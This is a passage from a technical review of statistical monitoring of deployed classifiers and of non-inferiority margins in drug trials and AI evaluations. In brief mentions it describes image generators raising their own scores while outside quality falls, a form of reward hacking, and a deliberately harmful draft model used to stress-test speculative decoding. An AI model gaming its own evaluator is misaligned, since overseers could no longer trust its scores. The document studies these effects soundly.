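If the target data keep changing, there is no single target risk to estimate. In that case, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the running risk, the average risk over all cases since deployment. After a long period of good performance, this average is slow to show a new failure. Suppose the classifier has a 10% error rate for its first 10,000 labelled scans, or 200 days, and then a software update to the scanner doubles the error rate to 20%. The running risk passes 12% only after another 2,500 scans, or 50 days. Reaching an alarm line of 14.5% takes 164 days from the update, before any allowance for sampling error in the new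 scans.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that the risk never exceeds the limit, and they use a betting process like the one above. This is the question a hospital would ask, but the delay remains. With the multipliers of 1.44 and 0.94, a gambler who kept betting through a good period of 1,000 scans at a 10% error rate would typically have less than a hundred-millionth of a unit left. If the error rate then jumped to 20%, the gambler would need about 950 scans to reach 20 units, compared with 130 from a fresh start. Timans and colleagues show that, in general, the worst-case delay grows with the time before the shift.

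They shorten the delay with a sliding window, which uses only the most recent cases, but warn that this makes false alarms more likely. In their experiments on satellite images from successive years, the betting process was the fastest of the methods with a guarantee on false alarms. Comparing the observed running average with the limit, without allowing for sampling error, raised alarms too early in some settings.

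Dubey and Huo keep the guarantee by dividing the starting stake among gamblers who begin at different times. If 1,000 gamblers each get a thousandth of a unit and begin one scan apart, the one who starts just as the classifier fails has lost nothing. That gambler has to multiply the stake by 20,000 instead of 20, but this takes only about 420 scans. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the failure.

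Another option is to start a new test every day and raise the alarm when any of the running tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that although each test has a lifetime false alarm rate of δ, running them together guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ days. With δ = 0.05, that is 20 days. A hospital that would tolerate one false alarm every 1,000 days could set δ to 0.001, but it would then need a little over twice as many scans to detect a real failure. For a system that will run for years, an average time between false alarms may be easier to plan around than a 5% chance of ever raising one.

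### Adding synthetic labels

Fifty labels a day is a lot of work for radiologists. In prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, a second model labels most of the cases and a few true labels correct its mistakes. Suppose the second model disagrees with the classifier on 8% of the unlabelled scans. On the scans that radiologists have labelled, it disagrees with the classifier on 7%, but the classifier is really wrong on 11%. The second model therefore misses 4 points of error, and the corrected estimate is 8 + 4 = 12%. In general,

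estimated risk = η × (average loss by synthetic labels on unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − η × loss by synthetic labels) on labelled cases

The setting η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. Because the labelled cases remove the bias, the estimate is correct on average for any η, however poor the second model is. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The false alarm guarantee holds however poor the synthetic labels are, provided that η at each step depends only on earlier data.

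They used 1 true label and 15 synthetic ones at each step. In the first experiment below, they gradually added noise to photographs. In the second, they monitored a small language model that received harder questions from step 200 onwards.

| Experiment | Risk crosses the limit | Alarm with synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
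| Language-model questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The synthetic labels cut the delay by a fifth for images and by about an eighth for the language model, which are modest gains from 15 times as many cases. The delay was shorter with a better labelling model. With the method's adaptive choice of η, the alarm on the language-model task came on average at step 509 when a model with 3 billion parameters supplied the labels, and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. A label-free monitor raised no alarm on the images during the period tested.

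The total false alarm rate in these experiments was 0.25, with 0.20 for the target (δ_T) and 0.05 for the source. A hospital would probably find a one-in-four chance of a false alarm too high. By Zhang and colleagues' approximation for a model that is already failing when monitoring starts, the delay in detecting the failure is proportional to ln(1/δ_T), so cutting δ_T from 0.20 to 0.04 would double the delay.

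Synthetic labels can also delay the alarm. They add their own noise and widen the range of possible estimates from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], which loosens the confidence sequence. With η = 1, 15 synthetic labels for each true one and similar error rates under both kinds of label, synthetic labels make the estimate less noisy only if errors measured against them have a correlation above about 0.53 with errors measured against the true labels. The adaptive version estimates the best η from recent data, which protects against a poor labelling model.

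### Monitoring with no new labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to settings where true labels are unavailable, as when a bank must wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. They train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each case. Such predictions are usually poor, so the monitor uses them only to flag cases where the error is probably high, rather than averaging them.

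The flagging threshold comes from labelled source data. Amoukou and colleagues search a grid of thresholds for the one that catches the most high-error cases while keeping false flags below a set share of all flags, 20% in their experiments. After deployment, the monitor calculates

lower bound on high-error cases = share flagged now − share falsely flagged on the source − allowances for sampling error

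and raises an alarm if this exceeds the upper bound for the source plus the margin. For the X-ray classifier, a high error is simply a wrong answer. If the monitor flags 15% of the new scans, and on the source it falsely flagged 2% of all scans, then at least 13% of the new answers are probably wrong, before the allowances.

The subtraction is valid only if false flags are, on average, no more common after deployment than before. A new scanner could break this assumption if its images are unlike those the second model was trained on but the classifier still labels them accurately. The hospital would then get a false alarm. Like the suitability filter, the method misses changes in the correct answers that leave the scans unchanged.

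The lower bound ignores high-error cases that the monitor fails to flag, so this test often misses real losses. Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer a version that compares the high-error cases flagged now with those flagged on the source. This version is more sensitive, but it no longer tests the total share of errors. If the second model became better at spotting errors on the new data, the alarm could sound even if errors had not increased.

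On thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the second version detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not directly comparable, because each method's own version with true labels determined which shifts counted as harmful. In one dataset, 48 of 62 shifts counted as harmful for one method and 10 for the other.

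A test on US census data used the same definition of harm for both methods. Models trained to predict incomes in one state in 2014 were then applied to other states and later years. The flagging method detected 48% of harmful shifts, compared with 1% for averaging, and about 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from the flagging method is therefore worth investigating, but the method would miss about half of harmful shifts. These results, like most tests of the suitability filter, use a margin of zero.

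### A proposal for digital health

Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper by Dolin, Li and colleagues. The paper describes current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline in performance.

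The paper proposes two tests of performance. The first is a harm-detection test with a margin called the "maximum tolerable performance degradation". The second checks whether current performance has fallen below a fixed minimum. The margin should reflect what counts as a clinically meaningful drop, but the paper gives no value for it and no procedure for choosing one.

Dolin and colleagues argue that formal tests suit regulators because the tests have stated error rates and others can reproduce them. They compare these tests with continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data. Continual learning needs frequent labels and changes the model constantly, so it is hard to say which version made a given mistake. The model can also follow random fluctuations and become less accurate without anyone noticing. These are good reasons to keep a separate test even for a model that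 updates itself.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Dolin and colleagues describe the first test as useful for demonstrating that performance has been sustained, but a harm-detection test that raises no alarm is not enough to show this. Second, most of the tests they list compare two fixed samples, one from before deployment and one from after, so a hospital that repeated them every month would have the same problem as the evaluator who checks every evening. They mention sequential methods as a way to save labels but don't build them into the two performance tests. They limit the proposal to predictive models and leave generative ones, such as language models, to future work.

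The hospital would need a non-inferiority test to demonstrate sustained performance. Timans and colleagues show that a betting process can provide one, and that a single pass remains valid as long as the data never change. If they do change, the pass covers only the period in which the hospital collected the tested data. The hospital could run the alarm continuously and schedule a non-inferiority test on recent scans, perhaps once a year and after any change of scanner or guideline.

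## How clinical trials justify a margin

The new hospital based its 2-point margin on what its radiologists could cope with. Drug regulators ask for stronger reasons, because too wide a margin could lead them to approve a drug that has no effect.

Researchers would ideally test a new drug against a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. But when a serious disease already has an effective treatment, it would be unethical to withhold a drug that prevents death or permanent injury, so they compare the new drug with the existing one. If patients do equally well on both, either both drugs work or neither does, and without an untreated group the trial can't show which.

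The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to use evidence from older trials when a trial compares a new drug with an existing one and has no placebo group. The main purpose of such a trial is to show that the new drug is better than a placebo, which is a lower standard than being as good as the existing drug.

### M1 and M2

The FDA sets the margin in two steps. The first uses data to estimate M1, the effect over placebo that researchers can rely on the existing drug to have. The second uses clinical judgement to choose M2, the largest part of that effect that the new drug may lose.

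Suppose an antibiotic raised the cure rate by 20 percentage points over placebo in earlier trials, with a 95% interval of 12 to 28. M1 is 12 points, the lower end of the interval, because the true effect could be that small. If the margin were 20, a new drug with a cure rate 15 points below the antibiotic's could pass, and if the antibiotic's true effect were 12, the new drug would be worse than placebo. If doctors want the new drug to preserve at least half of the 12-point effect, M2 is 6, and the test uses this as its margin m.

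The FDA usually compares the margin with the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, so α is 0.025. The table shows how the FDA would interpret five possible results for the new antibiotic.

| Observed loss (95% interval), in points | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 (−5 to 5) | Effective, and keeps enough of the old drug's effect |
| 3 (1 to 5) | The same, although the new drug is clearly worse than the old one |
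| 0 (−6.5 to 6.5) | Effective, but narrowly misses M2, so a matter for judgement |
| 4 (−1 to 9) | Effective, but may have lost too much |
| 8 (2 to 14) | No good evidence that the drug works at all |

The FDA is strict about M1 and more flexible about M2. It might accept a drug that could have lost 52% of M1 when the limit was 50%, but it would rarely accept one that could have lost all of M1. M2 can't exceed M1, even if doctors would consider a larger loss trivial.

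The agency used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Placebo trials of an older drug, streptokinase, showed that it reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. Reteplase had to preserve half of that lower bound, so its trial had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. The trial ruled this out, and the FDA approved the drug.

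### Fixed margins and synthesis

The method above is the fixed-margin method, or "95%-95%" method, because it uses one 95% interval for the old trials and another for the new one. The alternative, synthesis, combines both sets of results in a single calculation. Let H be the old drug's estimated effect over placebo, SE_H its standard error, and SE_N the standard error of the new trial. To show that the new drug preserves half of the effect, the two methods require:

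Fixed margin: d̂ + 1.96 × SE_N ≤ ½ × (H − 1.96 × SE_H)

Synthesis: d̂ + 1.96 × √[ SE_N² + (½ × SE_H)² ] ≤ ½ × H

In the antibiotic example, H is 20 and SE_H is 4.1. If SE_N is 3, the new drug passes the fixed-margin test with an observed loss of up to 0.1 points and the synthesis test with a loss of up to 2.9. The fixed-margin method is stricter because it allows for an unlucky result in both sets of trials at once.

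The fixed-margin test's extra strictness helps if the old drug has become less effective. Suppose the old drug's true effect is now only 5 points. A new drug no better than placebo would be 5 points worse than the old one. It would pass the fixed-margin test about 5% of the time and the synthesis test about 24% of the time. The FDA therefore prefers a fixed margin for showing that a new drug works at all, but accepts synthesis for showing that the new drug preserves enough of the old one's effect.

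The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for comment until May 2026, disagrees about the second use. Synthesis produces no margin in percentage points, so doctors cannot judge beforehand whether the permitted loss is acceptable. The agency therefore wants a fixed margin whenever the size of the loss matters clinically. It also warns that a fixed margin's extra strictness may not be enough if the old effect has changed, and that nobody knows how large this protection is until the new trial ends.

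### Whether the old effect still holds

Both methods assume constancy, meaning that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. This assumption can fail when general care improves. Trials established that drugs called ACE inhibitors reduce deaths from heart failure, but doctors have since added other effective drugs to the standard treatment. The FDA notes that nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would have the same effect when added to these.

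Constancy also depends on how researchers express the effect. If a drug always prevents a quarter of deaths, it saves 20 patients per hundred when 80 would otherwise die, but only 5 when 20 would otherwise die. An M1 of 20 percentage points, taken from the first group, would be four times too large for the second. Death rates in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials fell over time, so the FDA switched to ratios for later drugs of this kind.

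Sometimes the old trials can't support any margin. Five placebo trials of aspirin after a heart attack, published in the 1970s and in 1980, found fewer deaths among patients taking aspirin. The sixth and largest found more deaths with aspirin (10.9%) than with placebo (9.7%). The FDA combined all six and got a risk ratio of 0.86, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. It concluded that researchers could not use aspirin as the comparison drug in a non-inferiority trial of deaths. Leaving out the sixth trial would have produced a margin, but there was no good medical reason to do so.

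For bacterial pneumonia, there are no placebo trials of the comparison drugs, so the FDA relied on patient records from 1929 to 1962. Between 31% and 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of those given antibiotics. The FDA considers a margin of about 10 percentage points valid, and the benefit of treatment was almost certainly larger than that. But if 5% of patients die on the existing drug, a 10-point margin would allow a death rate of 15% on the new one. The old records are good evidence that a drug within the margin beats no treatment, but they don't show that tripling the death rate is acceptable.

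### Whether the trial could have found a difference

Regulators also require assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to detect a difference of a given size if one exists. Suppose the old drug cures 80% of the patients who take it and the new one 70%, but four in ten patients in each group stop taking their drug, and those who stop have the same cure rate in both groups. The difference between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. Problems like this make a trial less likely to show that a drug beats placebo, but they can help an inferior drug pass a non-inferiority trial.

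Even well-run trials can lack assay sensitivity. Trials in depression and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo, so the FDA warns that non-inferiority trials in these conditions may be uninformative. The best remedy is a three-arm trial, which compares the new drug, the old drug and a placebo directly. The European Medicines Agency considers this design scientifically ideal, but it is ethical only if a period on placebo would do patients no lasting harm.

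### How much loss to allow

In heart-disease trials, the usual M2 is half of M1. The FDA acknowledges that this choice is partly practical, because preserving more of the effect would require impossibly large trials. For antibiotics, a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points is common. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the draft guidance defined M2 vaguely and subjectively, but the final version gave no new definition.

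The European draft is stricter and does not accept preserving a fraction of the effect as sufficient clinical justification for a margin, because half of a very large benefit may be far too much to lose. The agency wants researchers to explain what the loss would mean for patients and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. If no feasible trial could rule out an important loss, researchers should say so instead of choosing a margin they can achieve.

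The two regulators also disagree about whether a drug's other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow one for a drug with fewer side effects. The European agency would keep the usual margin and weigh any advantages after the trial has demonstrated them. The European approach is safer when the advantage is unproven, but it makes less difference when the advantage is certain from the start, as when a tablet replaces an injection.

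Many researchers follow neither approach. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of articles in major medical journals, found that more than half of the articles did not try to justify the margin, and very few mentioned preserving the existing treatment's effect. Some justifications only called the margin "deemed appropriate". *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that 63% of margins were absolute. Where researchers had stated how often they expected patients on standard care to have the outcome, the estimate was too high 62% of the time. Such an overestimate makes an absolute margin too generous, as it did in the heart stent trial.

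### Ruling out excess harm

The FDA's guidance explicitly excludes non-inferiority trials of a drug's safety from its scope. The European draft covers them, under the name "non-inferior safety". Researchers compare the new drug with an existing drug, a placebo or no treatment, and try to rule out an unacceptable increase in the risk of a side effect. Doctors judge how large an increase is acceptable. Researchers don't need an M1, because they aim to limit a harm rather than infer a benefit over a missing placebo group.

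Ruling out a modest increase in a rare harm takes a very large trial. If a drug has no effect on the risk of heart attack, researchers need to observe about 460 heart attacks to exclude a 30% increase with α = 0.025 and 80% power. If 2% of patients have one each year, researchers must follow about 23,000 patients for a year. Poor adherence is a problem here too, because patients who stop taking a drug are less likely to suffer its side effects.

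### An 8-point margin in practice

Lyttle, Bielicki and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy, safety and impact on antimicrobial resistance of duration and dose*, set out the plan for CAP-IT, a trial of the antibiotic amoxicillin in children with pneumonia. The trial compared three with seven days of treatment after leaving hospital, and a lower with a higher dose. The main outcome was whether a child needed more antibiotics for a respiratory infection within four weeks. The researchers expected this to happen to 15% of children and set the margin at 8 percentage points, so they would have tolerated a rise to 23%. Their sample-size calculation assumes this margin rather than deriving it from placebo trials.

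*Effect of amoxicillin dose and treatment duration* (2021) reports that 12.5% of children needed further antibiotics in both the three-day and seven-day groups. The difference before rounding was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval of −3.8 to 3.9, well within the 8-point margin. Three days would also have passed with a margin of 4 points, so a reader who thinks 8 is too generous can still accept this result. The margin matters more for children with severe pneumonia, for whom the upper bound for the lower dose was a 10-point increase, outside the margin.

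Assay sensitivity is a concern, because no test reliably distinguishes bacterial from viral pneumonia, and antibiotics don't help against viruses. If many of the children had viral infections, the two durations would look similar whatever their effect on bacteria. But the three-day group took a placebo on days four to seven, so the trial directly measured whether those extra days helped the children doctors actually treat. Doctors therefore don't need an M1 from older trials to decide whether to shorten the course, though they would need one to conclude that three days of amoxicillin is better than none.

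### Do margins prevent decline on average?

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, estimated how often a treatment worse than the old one passes a trial, given the margins researchers were using. They collected 174 trials from two registers and four leading medical journals. In the 112 trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the median margin was 10 percentage points.

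For each trial, they simulated 10,000 repeats with the same sample size and margin, drawing the new treatment's true effect at random each time. They then calculated what share of the treatments that passed were really worse than the old ones. That share depends on how many new treatments are worse to begin with, so they tried three assumptions about that number.

| Share of new treatments that are worse | Average share among those that pass |
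|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

They focused on the middle assumption, under which a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse than the old one. This chance exceeded 50% in 64% of the trials. The median was lower when the main outcome was death (41%, against 58% for other outcomes), which suggests that researchers choose stricter margins when more is at stake.

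The study's evidence does not fully support its title. Gladstone and Vach cite two reviews in which new treatments were on average about as good as old ones, which fits the first assumption better than the second. Under the first, only 36% of approved treatments would be worse. The calculation also counts any true loss as degradation, even one far too small to matter to a patient. It does show that typical margins screen out only a modest share of inferior treatments, so the average quality of the treatments that pass depends heavily on the quality of those that researchers test.

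Gladstone and Vach propose a third limit, M3, under which fewer than half of approved treatments would be worse than the old ones, even under their middle assumption. When the old treatment succeeds in 80% of patients, M3 is 7 to 9 points, depending on the trial's power, and the trial needs roughly 700 to 1,400 patients. M3 addresses the average across many trials, not the gradual decline that can occur when each approved treatment becomes the standard for the next.

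### What would play the part of placebo for a model

The closest equivalent of placebo is what would happen without the model, which for the X-ray classifier might be radiologists reading scans unaided. Suppose an earlier study found that the classifier raised the accuracy of their final readings by 5 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 7. M1 would be 3 points, and preserving half of that benefit would give an M2 of 1.5, which is stricter than the hospital's 2-point margin. The hospital would also have to measure the loss on the radiologists' final readings, because a 2-point fall in the classifier's own accuracy might barely affect those readings if radiologists catch most of its mistakes.

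Random guessing is a poor substitute for placebo. On a test with four possible answers, guessing scores 25%. A model that scores 85% has an effect of 60 points, so a margin that preserves half of that effect would allow its score to fall to 55%. This is an extreme form of the European agency's objection, which applies to any baseline that nobody would use. If the hospital would otherwise keep an older classifier, the relevant comparison is with that classifier. The margin then depends on how much loss is acceptable, as M2 does, and there may be no useful M1.

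For harmful answers from a chatbot, the European approach to drug safety is a better guide than M1 and M2. The developer has to decide how large an increase in harmful answers is acceptable, and preserving half of a benefit has no obvious meaning in that case.

The constancy assumption is less of a problem for models than for drugs. An evaluator can run the old model, the new one and a simple baseline on the same stored scans, as in a three-arm trial, without depriving any patient of treatment. But the hospital still relies on the assumption if it takes its estimate of the classifier's benefit from another hospital, where the radiologists may be less experienced or have less time per scan. To measure the benefit at its own site, the hospital would need to have some patients' scans read without the classifier, which could be as hard to justify as giving a placebo if the classifier is known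 to save lives.

Assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a real difference between treatments, applies almost unchanged to tests of models. If each scan has one of two labels and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true loss of 3 points appears as 2.4. Questions that are too easy can hide a loss completely. An evaluator can check whether the test detects losses by including a model already known to be worse, such as a heavily compressed version. If that model also passes, the new model's pass is little evidence that its loss is acceptable.

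## How AI evaluators choose and defend their margins

Developers who compare two versions of a model rarely have placebo trials on which to base a margin. In studies from 2026, margins for a drop in a benchmark score ranged from 0.23 to 5.55 points. Some evaluators based the margin on how large a loss would change a decision, while others based it on a fraction of an earlier improvement or on the noise in their own measurements.

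### The smallest loss that would change a decision

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether language models score differently on safety benchmarks when they run inside a scaffold, software that controls how a model is called and what it sees. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. Before collecting data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in either direction. Gringras describes this as the smallest difference that "could plausibly affect a deployment decision".

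The first scaffold, ReAct, lets the model reason in steps and call simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results. Over all four benchmarks combined, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the score by 0.8 points, with 90% intervals well inside the margin, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

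The results for separate benchmarks are less tidy. The table gives the loss in points with its 90% interval, and negative numbers are gains.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.2 (−0.3 to 0.7) | 7.6 (6.5 to 8.6) | 8.3 (7.5 to 9.2) |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.1) | −2.1 (−3.3 to −0.9) | −0.2 (−2.1 to 1.5) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.1) | −4.1 (−5.1 to −3.2) | 19.4 (18.1 to 20.5) |
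| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | 5.2 (4.1 to 6.4) | 0.5 (−0.3 to 1.2) | −6.7 (−8.4 to −5.0) |

Only four of the 12 comparisons show equivalence within 2 points: ReAct on the first three benchmarks, and the multi-agent scaffold on the last. The multi-agent scaffold passes overall because its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ.

Gringras also names 1, 3 and 5 points as alternative margins for checking the result. Applying them to the intervals above gives these counts. In the last column, gains are ignored and only the loss has to be within the margin.

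| Margin | Equivalent (of 12) | Non-inferior (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 5 |
| 2 points | 4 | 8 |
| 3 points | 5 | 8 |
| 5 points | 6 | 8 |

Testing for equivalence makes sense for Gringras's main question, whether scaffolds change what a benchmark measures. Someone deciding whether to release a product would usually care only about losses, and when only losses count, the same four comparisons fail whether the margin is 2, 3 or 5 points. A reader who finds 2 points too strict can still use the results.

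The stated reason for the margin is harder to assess because it leaves out which decision a 2-point loss would affect. Such a loss means one more bad answer in 50, and how much that matters depends on the kind of error. Some BBQ questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. With the critic, the models' accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on these questions but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage did contain the answer.

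All the performance lost on BBQ in the multi-agent setup therefore comes from questions the models could have answered. In a follow-up experiment, strong instructions to look for bias also pushed models towards saying that the answer could not be determined. A company worried mainly about discrimination might accept this loss, but one building a document search tool would not.

Gringras's second reason for the margin is that 2 points is smaller than the gap between the best and worst models on each of the benchmarks. That comparison doesn't show that users would tolerate a loss within the margin.

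A margin this narrow also requires the test conditions to stay fixed. On matched questions, models scored 94.3% on BBQ when they chose from a list of answers and 99.2% when they wrote their own. On sycophancy, the figures were 33.7% and 53.3%. Software marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the written ones, so these gaps reflect the marking method as well as the models' behaviour. They explain part of the map-reduce result, since that scaffold usually removed the answer options before passing on the parts of a question. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA, and the fifth recovered none.

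Finally, the margin applies to an average over six models, but a company usually deploys only one. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Testing each model against a 2-point margin would take many more questions. By Gringras's calculation, which assumes separate samples, 500 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points from a score of 90%.

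### When the exact margin hardly matters

Some comparisons show so little change that any reasonable margin would lead to the same conclusion. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) used a margin of 3 points in either direction to test speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, or pieces of words, and the large model checks them. If the draft model is less safe than the large one, some of its unsafe behaviour might get past the check.

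In the main experiment, 25 of 27 comparisons passed the equivalence test. The other two were on general knowledge and science benchmarks where both versions got the maximum score, and the formula for the confidence interval doesn't work at that score.

Kadadekar also reports that the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points, more than twice the margin. An experiment that insensitive should not be able to rule out a 3-point loss. This discrepancy probably arises because the calculation ignores the pairing of answers. Each pair of models had 468 safety prompts, and treating their answers as two separate samples of that size would give about the same figure.

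The paired answers are much more informative. With the stricter checking method, the safety verdict changed in only ten of 2,859 comparisons. Even if all ten were losses among the 1,404 comparisons that used safety prompts, the observed loss would be 0.7 points. The large model in these tests always picked the most likely next token, so in theory the checking procedure should reproduce its usual output except for rounding errors. When Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, the final output was the same as with the ordinary draft model on all 4,006 samples.

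The evidence for individual tasks is weaker. The TruthfulQA part had 50 prompts, so one changed answer would move the score by 2 points, and a test with no changes would still be compatible with a true loss of 5.8 points. For such small tasks, the result is convincing because of the theoretical argument, which applies only to the setting Kadadekar tested, where the model doesn't choose tokens at random.

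### Half of an earlier gain

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, borrowed a method from drug trials. They studied image generators that can also judge images and so can be trained on their own scores. This training takes few resources, but it can raise a generator's scores for its own images while outside measures of quality fall.

One remedy is to have a separate model judge every image during training, but that is slow. On one generator, a training step took 10.4 seconds with this judge and 2.5 seconds with none. Chen and Pan wanted to show that outside judges could score only one image in 16 or 32 without much loss of quality. They set the margin as follows:

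m = the larger of ½ × (score with every image judged − score with no outside judge) and 2 × SE of the untrained model's score

Heart-disease trials usually base M2 on preserving half of an effect. Here the first term was always the larger one. The table gives scores out of 100 for two generators on two benchmarks of how well images match their prompts. The last column is the score with every image judged, minus the margin.

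| Generator and benchmark | Untrained | No outside judge | Every image judged | Margin | Lowest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE, GenEval | 49.5 | 44.9 | 56.0 | 5.55 | 50.45 |
| Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | 76.9 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 2.25 | 76.75 |
| Show-o2, GenEval | 73.0 | 69.4 | 76.8 | 3.7 | 73.1 |
| Show-o2, DPG-Bench | 85.0 | 82.1 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 84.0 |

Training without an outside judge made both generators worse. Chen and Pan measure the judge's benefit against this lowered performance, which makes the benefit, and therefore the margin, larger. On DPG-Bench, a method could stay within the margin and still leave the generator worse than it was before training. For Show-o2, the lowest score the margin allows is one point below the model's score before training.

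Their baseline is a fair choice for measuring what the judge contributes to training but a poor one for deciding what loss to accept, because a developer would keep the untrained generator instead. Half of the gain over the untrained scores would be 3.25 and 1.05 points for Scale-RAE and 1.9 and 0.45 points for Show-o2.

The paper's main result would hold under the stricter margins. With one image in 16 judged, the full method beat the every-image judge on both benchmarks and both generators, and the lower confidence bounds on its advantage were all above zero. The simplest method with the same number of judged images is more likely to fail, because on Show-o2 it scored 0.4 points lower than the every-image judge on DPG-Bench. That is almost all of a 0.45-point margin, before allowing for sampling error.

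A margin based on a share of a gain also depends on how well the evaluator has measured that gain. The FDA would start from the lower confidence bound, but Chen and Pan use the observed difference. The second term of their formula is another weakness. If judging every image brought no benefit, the first term would be zero and the margin would be two standard errors, so a noisier benchmark would permit a larger loss.

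### Margins based on noise

It can seem reasonable to ignore any loss that is no larger than the normal variation in a score. The trouble appears when such a margin enters a non-inferiority test. Suppose an evaluator sets m at k standard errors. The pass rule at α = 0.05 was d̂ + 1.645 × SE ≤ m, so it becomes

d̂ ≤ (k − 1.645) × SE

With k = 3, a model passes if its observed loss is at most 1.355 standard errors. That allowance is larger when the evaluator collects less data. The table applies the rule to an X-ray classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% at the original hospital to 86% at the new one.

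| Scans per hospital | Margin of 3 SE, in points | Chance of passing with that margin | Chance of passing with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 69% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | almost none | almost none |

A non-inferiority test normally removes the incentive to collect few labelled cases, but a noise-based margin restores it. The incentive is weaker if the evaluator estimates the noise once, from earlier data, and then keeps the margin fixed. Even then, the margin reflects how variable the earlier test was, not how much loss of performance users can accept.

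Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into practical problems with this kind of margin in *Operon-S1*. They added a small decision model to an AI agent for biomedical research tasks, to make routine judgements such as which files are relevant or whether to stop a slow computation. They wanted to show that the added model reduced costs while accuracy stayed non-inferior, and based each benchmark's margin on how much the original agent's score varied between runs.

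On SeqQA, a benchmark of 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, two runs of the original agent happened to get nearly the same score. The standard deviation between them was 0.1 points, about what a difference of one question would produce, and the resulting margin was 0.23 points, or 1.4 questions. Two runs are too few to estimate variation reliably. If scores follow a normal curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With five runs, it would be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

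A test against a margin of 0.23 points was unlikely to succeed. Reaching 80% power at α = 0.05 would take about 11,700 questions, even if the two versions were equally accurate and disagreed on only 1% of them.

On BixBench-Verified-50, a set of 50 data-analysis tasks, the margin was 2.8 points. Hou and colleagues included a control version that records every decision point but never intervenes, so it should perform like the original agent. It scored 3.0 points lower, with a 95% interval from a loss of 9.2 to a gain of 2.3, and therefore failed the non-inferiority test. Repeating the same 50 tasks shows how much the agent varies from run to run, but the interval also has to account for the choice of tasks. On a third benchmark, SciAgentArena, the original agent had completed only one run, so there was no standard deviation from which to set a margin.

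The study's main hypothesis would have failed even without these problems, because it also required lower costs on at least four of five benchmarks, and no version lowered them on more than two. But the problems show that a noise-based margin can be too strict as easily as too lenient, depending on chance variation in a handful of runs.

### How a noise margin can change which method looks best

The margin can also affect research on monitoring tools. Nguyen and colleagues used a noise-based threshold of 4.8 points to sort 14 datasets into harmful and benign shifts, then compared their detector, CALD, with existing ones. CALD briefly retrains part of a model to contradict its own predictions on new data while staying correct on known cases. If the model can do both easily, the new data are probably unlike the old.

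Four of the datasets labelled benign had observed accuracy losses between 2.8 and 4.5 points, and an alarm on any of them counted as a mistake. A user with a 2-point margin would find all four losses too large and would want an alarm. The table shows how often CALD raised one with each of two underlying models, TabPFN and TabICL, and how often a simple detector did so by measuring the distance from new cases to their nearest neighbours in the old data.

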